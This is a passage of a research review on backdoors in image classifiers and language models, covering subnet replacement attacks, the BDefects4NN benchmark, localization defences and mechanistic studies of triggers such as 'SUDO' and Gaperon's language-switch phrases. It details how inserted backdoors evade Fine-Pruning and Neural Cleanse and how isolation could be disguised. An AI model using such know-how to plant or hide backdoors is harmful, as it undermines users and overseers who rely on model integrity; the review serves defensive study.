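Triggers that were harder to recognize needed wider chains. Qi and colleagues used two channels per layer to recognize a printed phoenix at different sizes, angles and brightness levels. The attack worked on 75% of 28 real photographs and lowered VGG16's accuracy on ImageNet from 73.36% to 67.17%. For a photo filter that changes the colours and sharpness of the whole image, even three channels couldn't reliably separate filtered images from ordinary ones. For this trigger, adjusting the chain's connection to the output traded attack success against clean accuracy, giving either 92.36% attack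 success with 63.01% clean accuracy or 17.97% attack success with 70.21% clean accuracy.

A poisoned network isn't limited in this way, because training can use as many channels as the backdoor requires. Gu and colleagues' BadNets results fit this pattern, since only triggers in a fixed position seemed to get dedicated filters. The trigger's complexity seems to affect how compact a backdoor can be, whether the attacker or the training process determines its location.

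### More isolated than a learned backdoor

Nothing in gradient descent favors cutting a backdoor off from the rest of a network. It changes a weight only when that reduces the training loss. A weak connection between a trigger channel and an ordinary channel does no harm as long as the network still gives the right labels, so the loss doesn't push that connection to exactly zero. Many training procedures also shrink all weights slightly at each step, but this usually leaves small values instead of thousands of exact zeros around one channel.

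Training also favours a backdoor that shares parts with the host, because the host's filters for edges and colours already provide some information about the trigger. Combining them is easier than building a separate detector from raw pixels. A procedure that rewarded sparse connections might produce something closer to a chain, but ordinary data poisoning doesn't.

Ablation gives unusually clear results here because the subnet is isolated. In a one-channel chain, only one channel in each layer carries the trigger's signal, and removing any of these channels ends the attack. Patching in the chain's final output from a run with the trigger would be enough to restore the attack. Both results follow from how the attacker built the chain, but knowing the answer in advance is useful for testing localization methods. *BDefects4NN* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes models made with this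 attack for that purpose.

Deleting the chain doesn't restore the original classifier, because the chain replaced some of the host's own channels. In this respect it is less separate than Tang and colleagues' module. In the ResNet-110 whose accuracy fell to 28%, a defender who removed the entire backdoor would still have a badly damaged classifier.

### Pruning and other defences

Although the backdoor is compact, Fine-Pruning can fail to remove it. Qi and colleagues tested the defence on two VGG16 networks for CIFAR-10, one with a poisoned backdoor and one with a chain. They let it prune up to 95% of the last convolutional layer's channels and lower clean accuracy by up to 20%, then fine-tuned for 20 passes through the data.

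| Backdoor | Attack success before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 100.00% / 0.00% | 93.11% / 73.70% |
| Subnet replacement | 97.75% / 99.03% | 92.40% / 70.46% |

Qi and colleagues explain that only the chain's final neuron has to be inactive on clean images. The chain's convolutional channels can be active on those images as long as its later layers cancel the signal, so a defence that removes the least active channels first may never remove them. The inactive final neuron probably also protects the chain from fine-tuning, just as lowered biases protect Hong and colleagues' edited neurons.

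A later test weakens the idea that Fine-Pruning separates inserted backdoors from learned ones. *BaDExpert* (2023) reports results for the original researchers' ResNet-110 networks and chains on CIFAR-10. Pruning continued until clean accuracy had fallen by about 10 points. The chain's success rate went from 99.9% to 100.0%, but a learned BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-18 also stayed at 100.0%.

Other defences did remove the chain. A repair based on Neural Cleanse adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and retrains the network on them. In *BaDExpert*, this lowered attack success to 1.2% and left clean accuracy slightly higher than before, at 91.9%. A good reconstruction of the trigger activates the chain, so retraining on these images can change its weights. Neural Attention Distillation, which trains a network on clean images to imitate a fine-tuned copy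 of itself, lowered attack success to 2.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 82.2%. Heavy retraining can therefore remove the chain even though clean images don't activate it.

The success of the Neural Cleanse repair is surprising because Qi and colleagues found that the method couldn't reconstruct the trigger in their VGG16. In the poisoned network, the three reconstructed masks had sizes between 3 and 4 and matched the real trigger. In the network with the chain, they had sizes between 44 and 77, much like those from a clean network, and the patterns looked like birds, the target class. Qi and colleagues suggest that the search follows gradients from the whole network, and that the chain contributes too little to those gradients to be detected. The chain may contribute a larger share in a narrower network such as ResNet-110. But the two tests also used different implementations, so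 the width of the host may not explain the different results.

Reading the weights would be a much simpler way to find the chain. In the notes to their *Subnet Replacement Attack* code, the researchers suggest that defenders could look for independent subnetworks or check the sums of weights. In a layer with 512 input channels, nearly all of the 4,608 weights into an ordinary output channel are non-zero, but only 9 of the weights into a one-channel chain are. An attacker could hide this by replacing the zeros with small random values, but that might let some of the host's activity into the chain. Checking for isolated channels would not help against ordinary data poisoning, which gives training no reason to isolate them.

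## BDefects4NN: 1,654 models with backdoors in known neurons

Comparisons of learned and inserted backdoors usually vary both how the backdoor got into the network and which neurons carry it. BDefects4NN, a database of 1,654 backdoored image classifiers, comes close to separating these two factors. Xiao and colleagues used data poisoning and subnetwork replacement to put backdoors into the same preselected neurons, then tested whether six localization methods could find those neurons.

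### Choosing the neurons before training

Xiao and colleagues started with clean classifiers of four architectures (VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) for three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the traffic signs in GTSRB). They treated each convolutional channel as one neuron and ranked the neurons in every layer by their contribution to the output on clean images of the target class. For a neuron with activation a, they estimated this as

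contribution = |a · ∂F/∂a|,

which approximates how much the output F would change if a were zero.

They then used the ranking to choose subnetworks. The first "small" subnetwork contains the top 5% of neurons in each layer, the second contains the next 5%, and so on, so 20 small subnetworks cover the whole network. Ten "middle" subnetworks each contain 10% of every layer, and five "large" ones each contain 20%. Another 20 "narrow" subnetworks have only one or two neurons per layer, like the chains in the Subnet Replacement Attack. Each classifier therefore has 55 possible insertion sites, ranging from the neurons that matter most for ordinary recognition to those that matter least.

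Three of the four attacks (BadNets, Blended and the Trojaning Attack) fine-tune the clean classifier on poisoned data. They update only the chosen subnetwork and the classification head, the final layer that turns features into class scores. The fourth, the Subnet Replacement Attack, cuts the chosen neurons off from the rest of the network.

These choices give 2,640 combinations. Xiao and colleagues set the subnetwork's outputs to zero in each resulting model and kept the model only if this lowered the attack success rate by more than 50 percentage points. This left 63% of the models. The share was lowest on CIFAR-100, at 52%. They attribute this to the dataset's larger number of classes, which leaves fewer spare neurons.

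In the models kept in BDefects4NN, attack success averaged 99.28%, and clean accuracy was 7.23 points lower than in the original classifiers. Larger subnetworks reduced clean accuracy more. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it was 91.27% with narrow subnetworks and 59.48% with large ones.

### Removing the subnetwork and removing everything else

On average, setting the chosen subnetwork to zero cut attack success by 88.79 points and clean accuracy by 10.07 points. The average drop in attack success is high partly because the database excludes models where the drop was 50 points or less.

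Xiao and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the chosen subnetwork and setting all the other neurons to zero. In the poisoned GTSRB models, this cut attack success by an average of 70.96 points. They argue that removing more than 80% of a network destroys its ability to recognize images, and the backdoor with it. Clean accuracy on GTSRB did fall by 91.22 points. But the backdoor may also have depended on the other neurons specifically, since in a poisoned model they still send the chosen neurons signals that may help detect the trigger. This experiment can't distinguish that dependence from general damage. A better test would replace the other neurons' activations with values from clean images, which would remove their information about the trigger but keep them active.

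Removing the large subnetworks also does general damage. On CIFAR-10, pruning exactly the infected neurons cut attack success by 90 to 98 points, depending on the architecture, but left clean accuracy at only about 16% to 25%, where guessing would give 10%. A network this damaged would probably lose most of its abilities, so the fall in attack success is weak evidence that those neurons in particular carried the backdoor. The evidence is much more convincing for the narrow subnetworks, where pruning cut attack success by 92 to 99 points and changed clean accuracy by no more than about a quarter of a point.

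The neurons in the large subnetworks also seem to contribute to the models' normal task. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned these neurons on clean images instead of pruning them, attack success fell by 90.19 points on average and clean accuracy rose by 2.31 points.

### Scoring a method against the known neurons

To score a localization method, Xiao and colleagues compare the neurons it names with the infected ones. They give each infected neuron a weight r, equal to its share of the subnetwork's total contribution when the trigger is present, so the weights add up to 1. If S is the set of infected neurons and N is the set the method names, the weighted Jaccard index is

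WJI = |S| · (sum of r over the infected neurons in N) / |S ∪ N|,

where |S| is the number of infected neurons and |S ∪ N| is the number of neurons in either set.

Suppose four neurons are infected, with weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and a method identifies four neurons as infected, but only two of them are. The two sets together contain six neurons. The method scores 4 × 0.8 / 6 = 0.53 if it found the two most important infected neurons, and 4 × 0.2 / 6 = 0.13 if it found the two least important. The ordinary Jaccard index would be 2/6 = 0.33 in both cases.

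Most of the methods had to select as many neurons in each layer as the subnetwork contained. If the subnetwork makes up a share p of each layer, choosing that many neurons at random would find about a share p of the infected ones and score about p/(2 − p). That is 2.6% for small subnetworks, 5.3% for medium ones and 11.1% for large ones.

The table shows scores averaged over the four architectures on CIFAR-10. Two of the methods, SLICER and deepmufl, come from general software testing and were not designed for backdoors. SLICER flags the neurons that contribute least on clean images, and deepmufl makes many slightly altered copies of the network and tests how they behave.

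| Method | Narrow | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel Lipschitz Pruning | 81.8% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 18.8% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 34.3% | 39.1% | 36.7% | 34.2% |
| SLICER | 4.6% | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| deepmufl | 4.4% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Random choice (estimate) | about 1% or less | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% |

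Channel Lipschitz Pruning's score fell from 81.83% on the smallest subnetworks to 18.80% on the largest. This is probably because when only one or two neurons per layer carry the backdoor, they have to amplify the trigger's signal strongly, which makes them stand out. When the backdoor is spread across a fifth of the layer, no single neuron needs to be unusually sensitive. With three other attacks on VGG-13, the method scored between 4% and 14% on large subnetworks, which is close to guessing or worse.

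Adversarial Neuron Pruning's performance changes little with subnetwork size. It is slightly less than half as good as Channel Lipschitz Pruning on narrow subnetworks and nearly twice as good on large ones, so the attacker's choice of size determines which method looks best. Xiao and colleagues also describe SLICER and deepmufl as improving when the subnetwork grows, but random guessing would produce most of deepmufl's improvement.

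The scores of Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse aren't comparable with the rest, because Xiao and colleagues ran both only on the second-to-last layer. Even a perfect search there would miss every infected neuron in the other layers. Pruning the neurons it found could still stop the attack, because the trigger's signal has to pass through that layer. In narrow VGG-13 models, Neural Cleanse scored only 21.02%, yet pruning the neurons it identified cut attack success by 84.81 points. Fine-tuning the same neurons cut it by only 1.57 points. Good pruning results therefore don't show that a method has found the whole backdoor.

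### The same neurons with a different insertion method

The insertion method affected the scores even when the candidate sites were the same. On ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, Adversarial Neuron Pruning scored an average of 21.9 points lower on replaced subnetworks than on BadNets models. The two general methods, deepmufl and SLICER, did better on replaced subnetworks. At the narrow size, they found almost none of the infected neurons in BadNets models, but scored 6.83 and 29.64 points higher, respectively, on replaced subnetworks.

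SLICER improves because it looks for neurons that contribute almost nothing to classifying clean images, and the neurons in a severed subnetwork fit that description. Poisoned neurons keep their ordinary connections, so they can carry the backdoor and still help classify clean images. The drop for Adversarial Neuron Pruning may also come from the severed connections. Its search only multiplies existing weights, so weights of zero stay at zero and the search can't reconnect the subnetwork to the host.

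The reversal is the database's most useful evidence about different ways of inserting a backdoor, because a difference in position is unlikely to explain it. The selection rule may have kept somewhat different subnetworks for the two attacks, but it chose from the same 55 candidates for both. The methods detect side effects of how the attacker built the backdoor, such as isolation from clean images, which can differ even when the backdoor is in the same place.

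### A trial on a language model

Xiao and colleagues also planted a backdoor in ChatGLM, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They randomly chose 10% of the neurons in each attention layer and fine-tuned them on reviews, a tenth of which contained the trigger "cf" and were labelled "negative". Attack success reached 99.70%, and clean accuracy was 95.29%.

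Fine-Pruning was the only one of the six methods that could be applied directly, and BDefects4NN used it on the last attention layer. The method scored 0.26%. Pruning the neurons it identified still left attack success at 99.63%. Fine-tuning those neurons was worse, because the model stopped classifying reviews altogether.

The low score is weak evidence that backdoors in language models are hard to locate. Xiao and colleagues put the infected neurons in every attention layer, so even a perfect search of the last layer would have missed most of them. The trial also used only one model and one method.

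### Why the database can't show where training would put a backdoor

Xiao and colleagues trained the poisoned models in BDefects4NN with everything frozen except the chosen subnetwork and the head. Training could change how the model used the chosen neurons but, unlike ordinary BadNets training, could not select different ones.

The selection rule then removes some of the models that might have revealed a preference. The head, which isn't part of the labelled site, could also change during training, so it might have learned to recognize the trigger from features that the frozen neurons already computed, largely bypassing the subnetwork. The attack would then survive when the subnetwork's outputs were set to zero, and the model would not enter the database. Other models may have failed because the attack never worked well. Xiao and colleagues chose the 50-point threshold because the drops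 tended to be either large or small. The 986 rejected models could be worth studying, especially the poisoned ones in which the attack worked but hardly depended on the subnetwork.

Xiao and colleagues defend the evaluation by comparing the restricted models with a VGG-13 poisoned with BadNets without freezing any neurons. They measured how much the trigger changed neurons' activations and how much the attack changed their Lipschitz constants. The relative changes were similar, averaging 1.22 and 1.20. They conclude that the differences in score come from the localization methods and not from the artificial set-up. They note that weight-based methods also beat activation-based ones in fully poisoned networks.

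Both points support using the database to compare methods, but they don't show that the two kinds of training use the same neurons, because two networks can have the same average change in different places. The comparison also covers only one architecture and one attack.

Xiao and colleagues consider TrojAI, an existing database for testing whether a model has a backdoor, unsuitable because its makers poisoned each network as a whole. This may change all of a network's neurons and, because networks are redundant, all of them may learn the trigger. If so, confining a backdoor to chosen neurons removes a central feature of ordinary poisoning. Wang and colleagues' pruning tests on BadNets models also suggested redundancy, but defenders have often stopped learned backdoors by removing a small part of a network, so "all neurons" is probably an overstatement.

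### Injected text and text memorized in ordinary training

The case for such a database would be stronger if localization methods were shown to rank in the same order when nobody has chosen which neurons hold the backdoor. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) makes this kind of comparison for text that language models have memorized, using one benchmark where the text's location in the model is known and one where it isn't.

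In the first, called INJ, they took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the model's MLP neurons and fine-tuned only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They then measured recall, the share of the chosen neurons that a method identifies.

The second benchmark, DEL, uses text that the models memorized during ordinary pre-training, such as famous quotations and software licences. Where a model stores this text is unknown, so Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that a method identified and measured how much of the text the model could still reproduce. They also checked whether it could still reproduce other memorized texts.

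They tested five methods. Hard Concrete and Slimming each learn a mask that keeps as few neurons as possible while the model still reproduces the text. Zero-Out removes neurons one at a time, Integrated Gradients adds up each neuron's influence as its activation rises from zero, and Activations ranks neurons by the size of their output. The table shows results for two models when each method selects 0.1% of the neurons in a layer and the injected site in INJ is also 0.1%.

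| Method | GPT2-XL, INJ recall | GPT2-XL, DEL accuracy lost (points) | Pythia-2.8B, INJ recall | Pythia-2.8B, DEL accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 34.6 | 48.5% | 29.0 |
| Slimming | 35.4% | 30.5 | 48.3% | 17.4 |
| Zero-Out | 14.3% | 29.8 | 16.5% | 14.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.8% | 25.8 | 18.0% | 16.7 |
| Activations | 7.5% | 14.8 | 21.6% | 13.0 |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

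Chang and colleagues conclude that the two benchmarks rank the methods consistently. For GPT2-XL, the order is identical. For Pythia-2.8B, Hard Concrete and Slimming lead on both benchmarks, but Activations comes third on injected text (INJ) and last on memorized text (DEL). For Pythia-6.9B, Activations ranks ahead of Integrated Gradients on INJ with a 0.1% site but behind it on DEL. The benchmarks therefore agree well on which methods are best, but less reliably on the others.

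The injected text was also easier to find when the site was smaller, as with Channel Lipschitz Pruning on backdoors. On GPT2-XL, Hard Concrete's recall rose from 29.7% with a 1% site to 47.5% with a 0.1% site, even though random guessing does ten times worse at the smaller size. Chang and colleagues point out that some of the weights they trained may not contribute to the memory. A method that leaves out such a weight loses recall, even though it is arguably right to do so.

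Agreement between rankings doesn't mean that the two kinds of memory occupy similar places. In INJ, the text is spread over all the layers because Chang and colleagues chose neurons in every layer. In DEL, they tested how spread out the memory was by switching off 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers of GPT2-XL, and then the same total number in a single layer. Spreading the removal over the layers erased more of the target text, which suggests that ordinary training had distributed the memory. The one exception was an early layer, where switching off neurons also badly damaged the model's recall of other texts.

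The neurons identified for a naturally memorized text were not exclusive to that text either. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy on the target text by 57.7 points and on other memorized texts by 14.7 points. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method picked some wrong neurons or the model uses the same neurons for several texts.

### Later studies with known sites

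More recently, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) questioned whether an imposed site stays separate from the rest of a network. In *Memorization Sinks*, they trained small language models on short stories and let repeated stories update only designated MLP neurons, while all other stories updated the remaining neurons. Removing the designated neurons should have erased only the repeated stories, but it also made the model worse at predicting new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues explain that the designated neurons are active while the others learn, so the others come to rely on them.

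In BDefects4NN, the neurons outside the subnetwork stay frozen during insertion, so they can't adapt in this way. If someone later fine-tuned the whole model, they could adapt, and the stored labels might no longer describe everything the backdoor uses.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that, under ordinary training, memorized random strings of tokens were easier to remove without harming the model than memorized natural stories. They did not test backdoors, but a trigger like "cf" resembles a random string more than a story, so a learned backdoor might be relatively easy to separate.

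In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) scaled up the known-site approach to language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the personal details of invented people into six groups and restricted each group's training updates to its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then used three unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget chosen information, to remove half the groups, and checked which weights had changed. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the site has a higher change score than one outside it, where 0.5 is chance.

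On email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three methods, SimNPO, scored only 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that Boglioni and colleagues had given the site's location, which scored 0.915. When they then fine-tuned the models on other personal data, the fewest forgotten addresses resurfaced with the method that had been given the location. But SimNPO held up equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences, so a precise location didn't always help.

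A score near chance is less surprising given that the site consists of individual weights chosen at random, without regard to the model's structure. Ordinary training might well store the same details in a more recognizable pattern. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized.

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), which also uses their models, distinguishes locating information from deciding where to remove it. In its controlled experiment, the injected site could be identified accurately, but its location did not predict which weights were better to edit.

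Researchers can avoid choosing a backdoor's location in advance by defining backdoor neurons as those whose activations change most when the trigger appears. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) takes this approach and measures how many of those neurons each defence finds. Its own method does well on all three datasets, whereas RNP, the most stable existing method, finds few of them on Tiny ImageNet when limited to selecting a small share of neurons. But the new method has an advantage because it reconstructs the same activation changes that define the backdoor neurons. Boglioni and colleagues make a related objection that using any localization method as the standard for others measures only whether the methods agree. The definition also needs support from ablation or patching in freely trained models, because a strong response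 to the trigger doesn't prove that a neuron affects the output.

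## Poisoned language models: which layers and attention heads carry the trigger

Several teams have used ablation and activation patching to locate the backdoors that language models learn from poisoned data, and their results differ. One team's results point to MLP blocks in the early layers, and another's to about 30 attention heads. Two studies of the same model family describe a signal that forms early and then runs through the rest of the network. The teams trained their models in very different ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the backdoors themselves.

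### Early MLP blocks in GPT-2

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel began with toy transformers with three layers and 338,000 parameters. They trained them on word lists in which positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. In 3% of the lists, a trigger word such as "love" switched the list from positive to negative. They measured the backdoor by the share of negative words among the model's ten highest-scoring next words. After a positive word and the trigger, this share was 35% in a model trained only on positive and negative words and 23% in one also trained on neutral words.

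Replacing the output of any one of the three MLP blocks with its average reduced this share to zero. Replacing the second attention layer's output in the same way raised the share to 44% and 63% in the two models. For the third attention layer, the result was 8% in the simpler model and 50% in the other. Lamparth and Reuel conclude that the MLP blocks matter most, although the 8% suggests that the simpler model also needed its third attention layer.

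They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model with 355 million parameters and 24 layers, on passages from books. In 3% of the passages, they inserted a three-word trigger phrase and replaced a later sentence with a toxic one. The backdoor was weak. On average, a toxicity classifier gave the model's text a 29% probability of being toxic when the trigger was present and 3% when it was absent.

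Averaging out the MLP block in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the score from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19. Averaging out any attention layer from 2 to 8 left it between 0.23 and 0.29, and nothing beyond layer 8 had much effect. Removing the first MLP block lowered the score to zero, but the model also stopped producing coherent text. Removing the blocks in layers 2 and 3 together gave 0.12, hardly lower than the 0.13 for layer 3 alone, so their effects aren't additive and other parts of the model must carry what remains.

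To check the location, Lamparth and Reuel replaced MLP blocks with much simpler ones. They collected a block's outputs, found the few directions along which those outputs varied most, and substituted

f(h) = Σ σ_i (a_i·h) a_i,

where h is the block's input, each a_i is one of the directions and σ_i is a strength that they could adjust. The replacement measures how much of the input lies along each direction and writes back a multiple of it. In the toy models, one or two directions were enough to reproduce the backdoor. In GPT-2 Medium, two directions in each of layers 2 and 3 raised the toxicity score from 0.12 to 0.19, and other strengths lowered it to 0.07.

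Lamparth and Reuel also tried this replacement in a GPT-2 Medium that had never trained on the trigger, and the score was only 0.03. It rose to 0.06 when they also mixed part of a swear word's embedding into the trigger's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the first layer. This method inserts the backdoor directly into layers they had chosen. The result shows that early MLP blocks can carry a weak version of the backdoor, and its weakness suggests that these blocks produced only part of the backdoor's effect in the poisoned model.

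Freezing parts of the model during fine-tuning gave different results from ablation. When the MLP block in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22 was frozen, the resulting backdoor scored between 0.12 and 0.14. Three of those four blocks are in layers where ablation had almost no effect. Freezing also changes what the rest of the model learns, so an experimenter who relied on it alone could have attributed the backdoor to almost any layer.

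### Attention heads in two chat models

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead searched for the attention heads that carry the trigger. They fine-tuned two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 examples with a poisoning rate of 10%. They made three backdoors for each model. The first makes the model misclassify news articles surrounded by certain odd sentences. The second makes it give a fixed refusal to any request that begins "Current year: 2024". The third makes it comply with harmful requests that contain "SUDO".

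To score the heads, they first recorded each head's average output at the final position over 96 inputs with the trigger. They then ran inputs without the trigger, substituted that average for one head's output at a time, and calculated

score = P(y′ | x, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n),

where x is the input, y′ is the attacker's output and n is its length in tokens. Taking the nth root gives a probability per token, so that long and short outputs are comparable. If a two-token output becomes four times as likely, going from 0.01 to 0.04, the probability per token rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the head scores 0.1.

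Most heads scored close to zero, but a few stood out, including one in layer 30 of Llama-2 that raised the probability of the fixed refusal by about 20% per token. Yu and colleagues then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero and ran the models on inputs with the trigger. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 8 removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
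|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong category | 100.0% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong category | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100.0% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

The paper's headline result, that removing 32 heads (about 3%) cuts attack success by more than 90%, holds in only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. In Qwen2.5, the fixed refusal still worked 90.6% of the time after the heads were removed.

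The most convincing case is harmful compliance in Llama-2. Yu and colleagues counted this attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so even nonsense from a model damaged by ablation would have counted as a success. The fall in the success rate to 3.5% therefore means the model was refusing again. For the other two backdoors, success requires particular words, so general damage to the model could also lower the rate. The table doesn't include a comparison with removing 32 random heads, which would have shown how much damage to expect.

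The fixed refusal may have survived the ablation because other heads or MLP blocks may also be able to produce it. The scores measure whether heads are sufficient to produce the refusal, while the ablation tests whether they are necessary. Yu and colleagues scored only attention heads, so their search would have missed any contribution from the MLP blocks.

They also summed the average outputs of the 32 heads to get a direction. Adding it to the final position at a single layer of Llama-2 produced the attacker's output on 48% to 85% of clean inputs, and subtracting it lowered attack success to between 0.4% and 4.7%. Sums from random heads had little effect. These figures are for the best layer in each case, usually an early or middle one. Subtraction reduced the fixed refusal in Llama-2 to 4.7%, whereas removing the same heads had left it at 69.5%. Subtraction is quite different from removal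 because it can push activations past their normal values, and at layer 16 it subtracts outputs that heads in later layers haven't produced yet. This is good evidence that one direction can control the backdoor, as Karayalçin and colleagues found in vision transformers, but little evidence about whether the model needs those 32 heads.

### The Gaperon triggers and when they entered training

All of those backdoors came from fine-tuning a finished model, but the triggers in the Gaperon models came from pre-training, when a model first learns language. In some of the training examples, which Lasnier and colleagues print, an English passage breaks off mid-sentence, the three Latin words follow, and the sentence continues in French. In others, a different trigger precedes a switch to German.

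Kulumba and colleagues describe the backdoor as present from the start, but neither Gaperon study reports how many poisoned passages were used or when in training they appeared. This matters because Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers "hijack" parts the model already used for choosing a language. If the model learned the triggers and the languages together, there may have been no finished language circuit to take over, and the same heads could have developed both functions at once. Copies of the model saved during training could show which function developed first.

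### Where the trigger signal forms

Lasnier and colleagues studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They used 1,000 English passages from after the models' training data ended, and cut each one off after 20 to 100 words. They then ran the models with a real trigger and with a fake one. They copied the residual stream from the real run into the fake one, at one layer and one position at a time, and measured

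Δ = log p(y | patched) − log p(y | unpatched),

where y is the first token of the passage's continuation in French or German.

Information about the trigger gathered at its last token between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this happened within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the depth, or roughly by layer 4 of 32. The largest model needed only the first four to seven layers, so the number of layers needed doesn't seem to grow in proportion to depth. The exception was the German trigger in the smallest model, whose signal appeared first at a token in the middle of the trigger and moved to the last token only around layer 12.

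Kulumba and colleagues studied only the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. They replaced the trigger with noise and restored the residual stream at the final position, one layer at a time. The recovered effect rose gradually through layers 3 to 7, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. This range is slightly later than the one Lasnier and colleagues found, probably because the noise hid a signal that was already detectable at layer 3 with ordinary English words.

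They then patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. The strongest head recovered 2% to 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%, so many other heads are also involved. When the trigger's nine fragments were in random order, every head recovered close to none of the effect, which shows that the heads respond to this particular sequence. Patching heads one at a time tends to understate the contribution of heads that work only in combination, such as a head in layer 6 that uses the output of heads in layers 3 to 5.

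The gathering may not be complete by layer 7, either. In a separate experiment, Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to the trigger's tokens. Blocking it only in the last layers changed nothing, but the backdoor's effect weakened as they extended the block back to layer 17. Copying layer 17's attention output recovered 22% of the effect on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. But switching off the layer's attention didn't reliably stop the backdoor, and they say its role is unclear.

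### Late heads that also serve ordinary French and German

Lasnier and colleagues scored attention heads in every layer, using each head's average output over all runs with the real trigger. To find the heads that ordinarily control the output language, they compared a passage that begins in French or German with the same passage in English, without any trigger. In both searches, most of the heads that stood out were in later layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one head in layer 27 and two in layer 30 stood out for both the French trigger and ordinary French. In that model, the ten strongest heads for the trigger and the ten strongest for the language had five heads in common for French and six for German.

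The ordinary language heads were also much the same for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, so poisoning can't have caused the overlap by turning trigger heads into language heads. The French and German triggers shared three of ten heads with each other in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest.

A shared head may be used differently in the two conditions, so Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output of each model's top shared head under both. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.13 for French in the smallest model and ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 in the other five cases. The 0.37, a fairly loose resemblance, was for French in the 8-billion-parameter model.

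Removing the shared heads made German continuations much harder for the models to predict than removing random heads did, both with the trigger and in ordinary text. For French, it made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways of producing it. The shared heads aren't necessary for the French trigger in the model that Kulumba and colleagues studied, even though copying the heads' outputs makes French more likely.

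### Is the middle-layer signal orthogonal to French?

The model needs a signal that Kulumba and colleagues' probes miss between the early heads and the last MLP block, most clearly in layers 17 to 26. They conclude that this signal travels in a part of the residual stream orthogonal to the direction that separates French from English.

A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are learned, and classifies the text as French if the result is positive. If the trigger adds a signal s to the activations, the result changes by w·s. If s is orthogonal to w, this change is zero, so the probe still classifies the text by its English context.

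That condition is easy to meet. Kulumba and colleagues trained each probe on 30 pairs of sentences, or 60 lists of activations. In a standard probe of this kind, w is a weighted sum of the training examples, so it lies in a space of at most 60 dimensions out of 4,096. The probe could not detect a signal confined to the other 4,036. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a signal unrelated to French would look orthogonal even if it took no special route.

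Kulumba and colleagues also tried to measure the angle directly. They subtracted the activations for each English sentence from those for its French translation and averaged the differences to get a "natural French" direction. The 30 differences pointed in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger is hardest to detect, their directions varied so much that, as the researchers acknowledge, there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. It is safer to conclude that the model depends on the signal and that probes trained on ordinary French don't detect it. Looking for early signs of a backdoor's output may therefore miss the backdoor.

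### Do the two Gaperon studies conflict?

Kulumba and colleagues found that single heads contribute only a little, whereas Lasnier and colleagues found a few heads that clearly stand out. These results are compatible, because Kulumba and colleagues tested individual heads only in layers 3 to 6. The early heads collect the trigger, and the late ones help to set the output language. The studies also agree about layer 17, since one of its heads is among those that Lasnier and colleagues found for both the French and the German triggers.

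The two studies are harder to reconcile on layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as passing through layers 8 to 30 with no component adding to it except layer 17, whose contribution is unstable. But Lasnier and colleagues' strongest French heads are in that range, and the heads' outputs partly resemble those for ordinary French.

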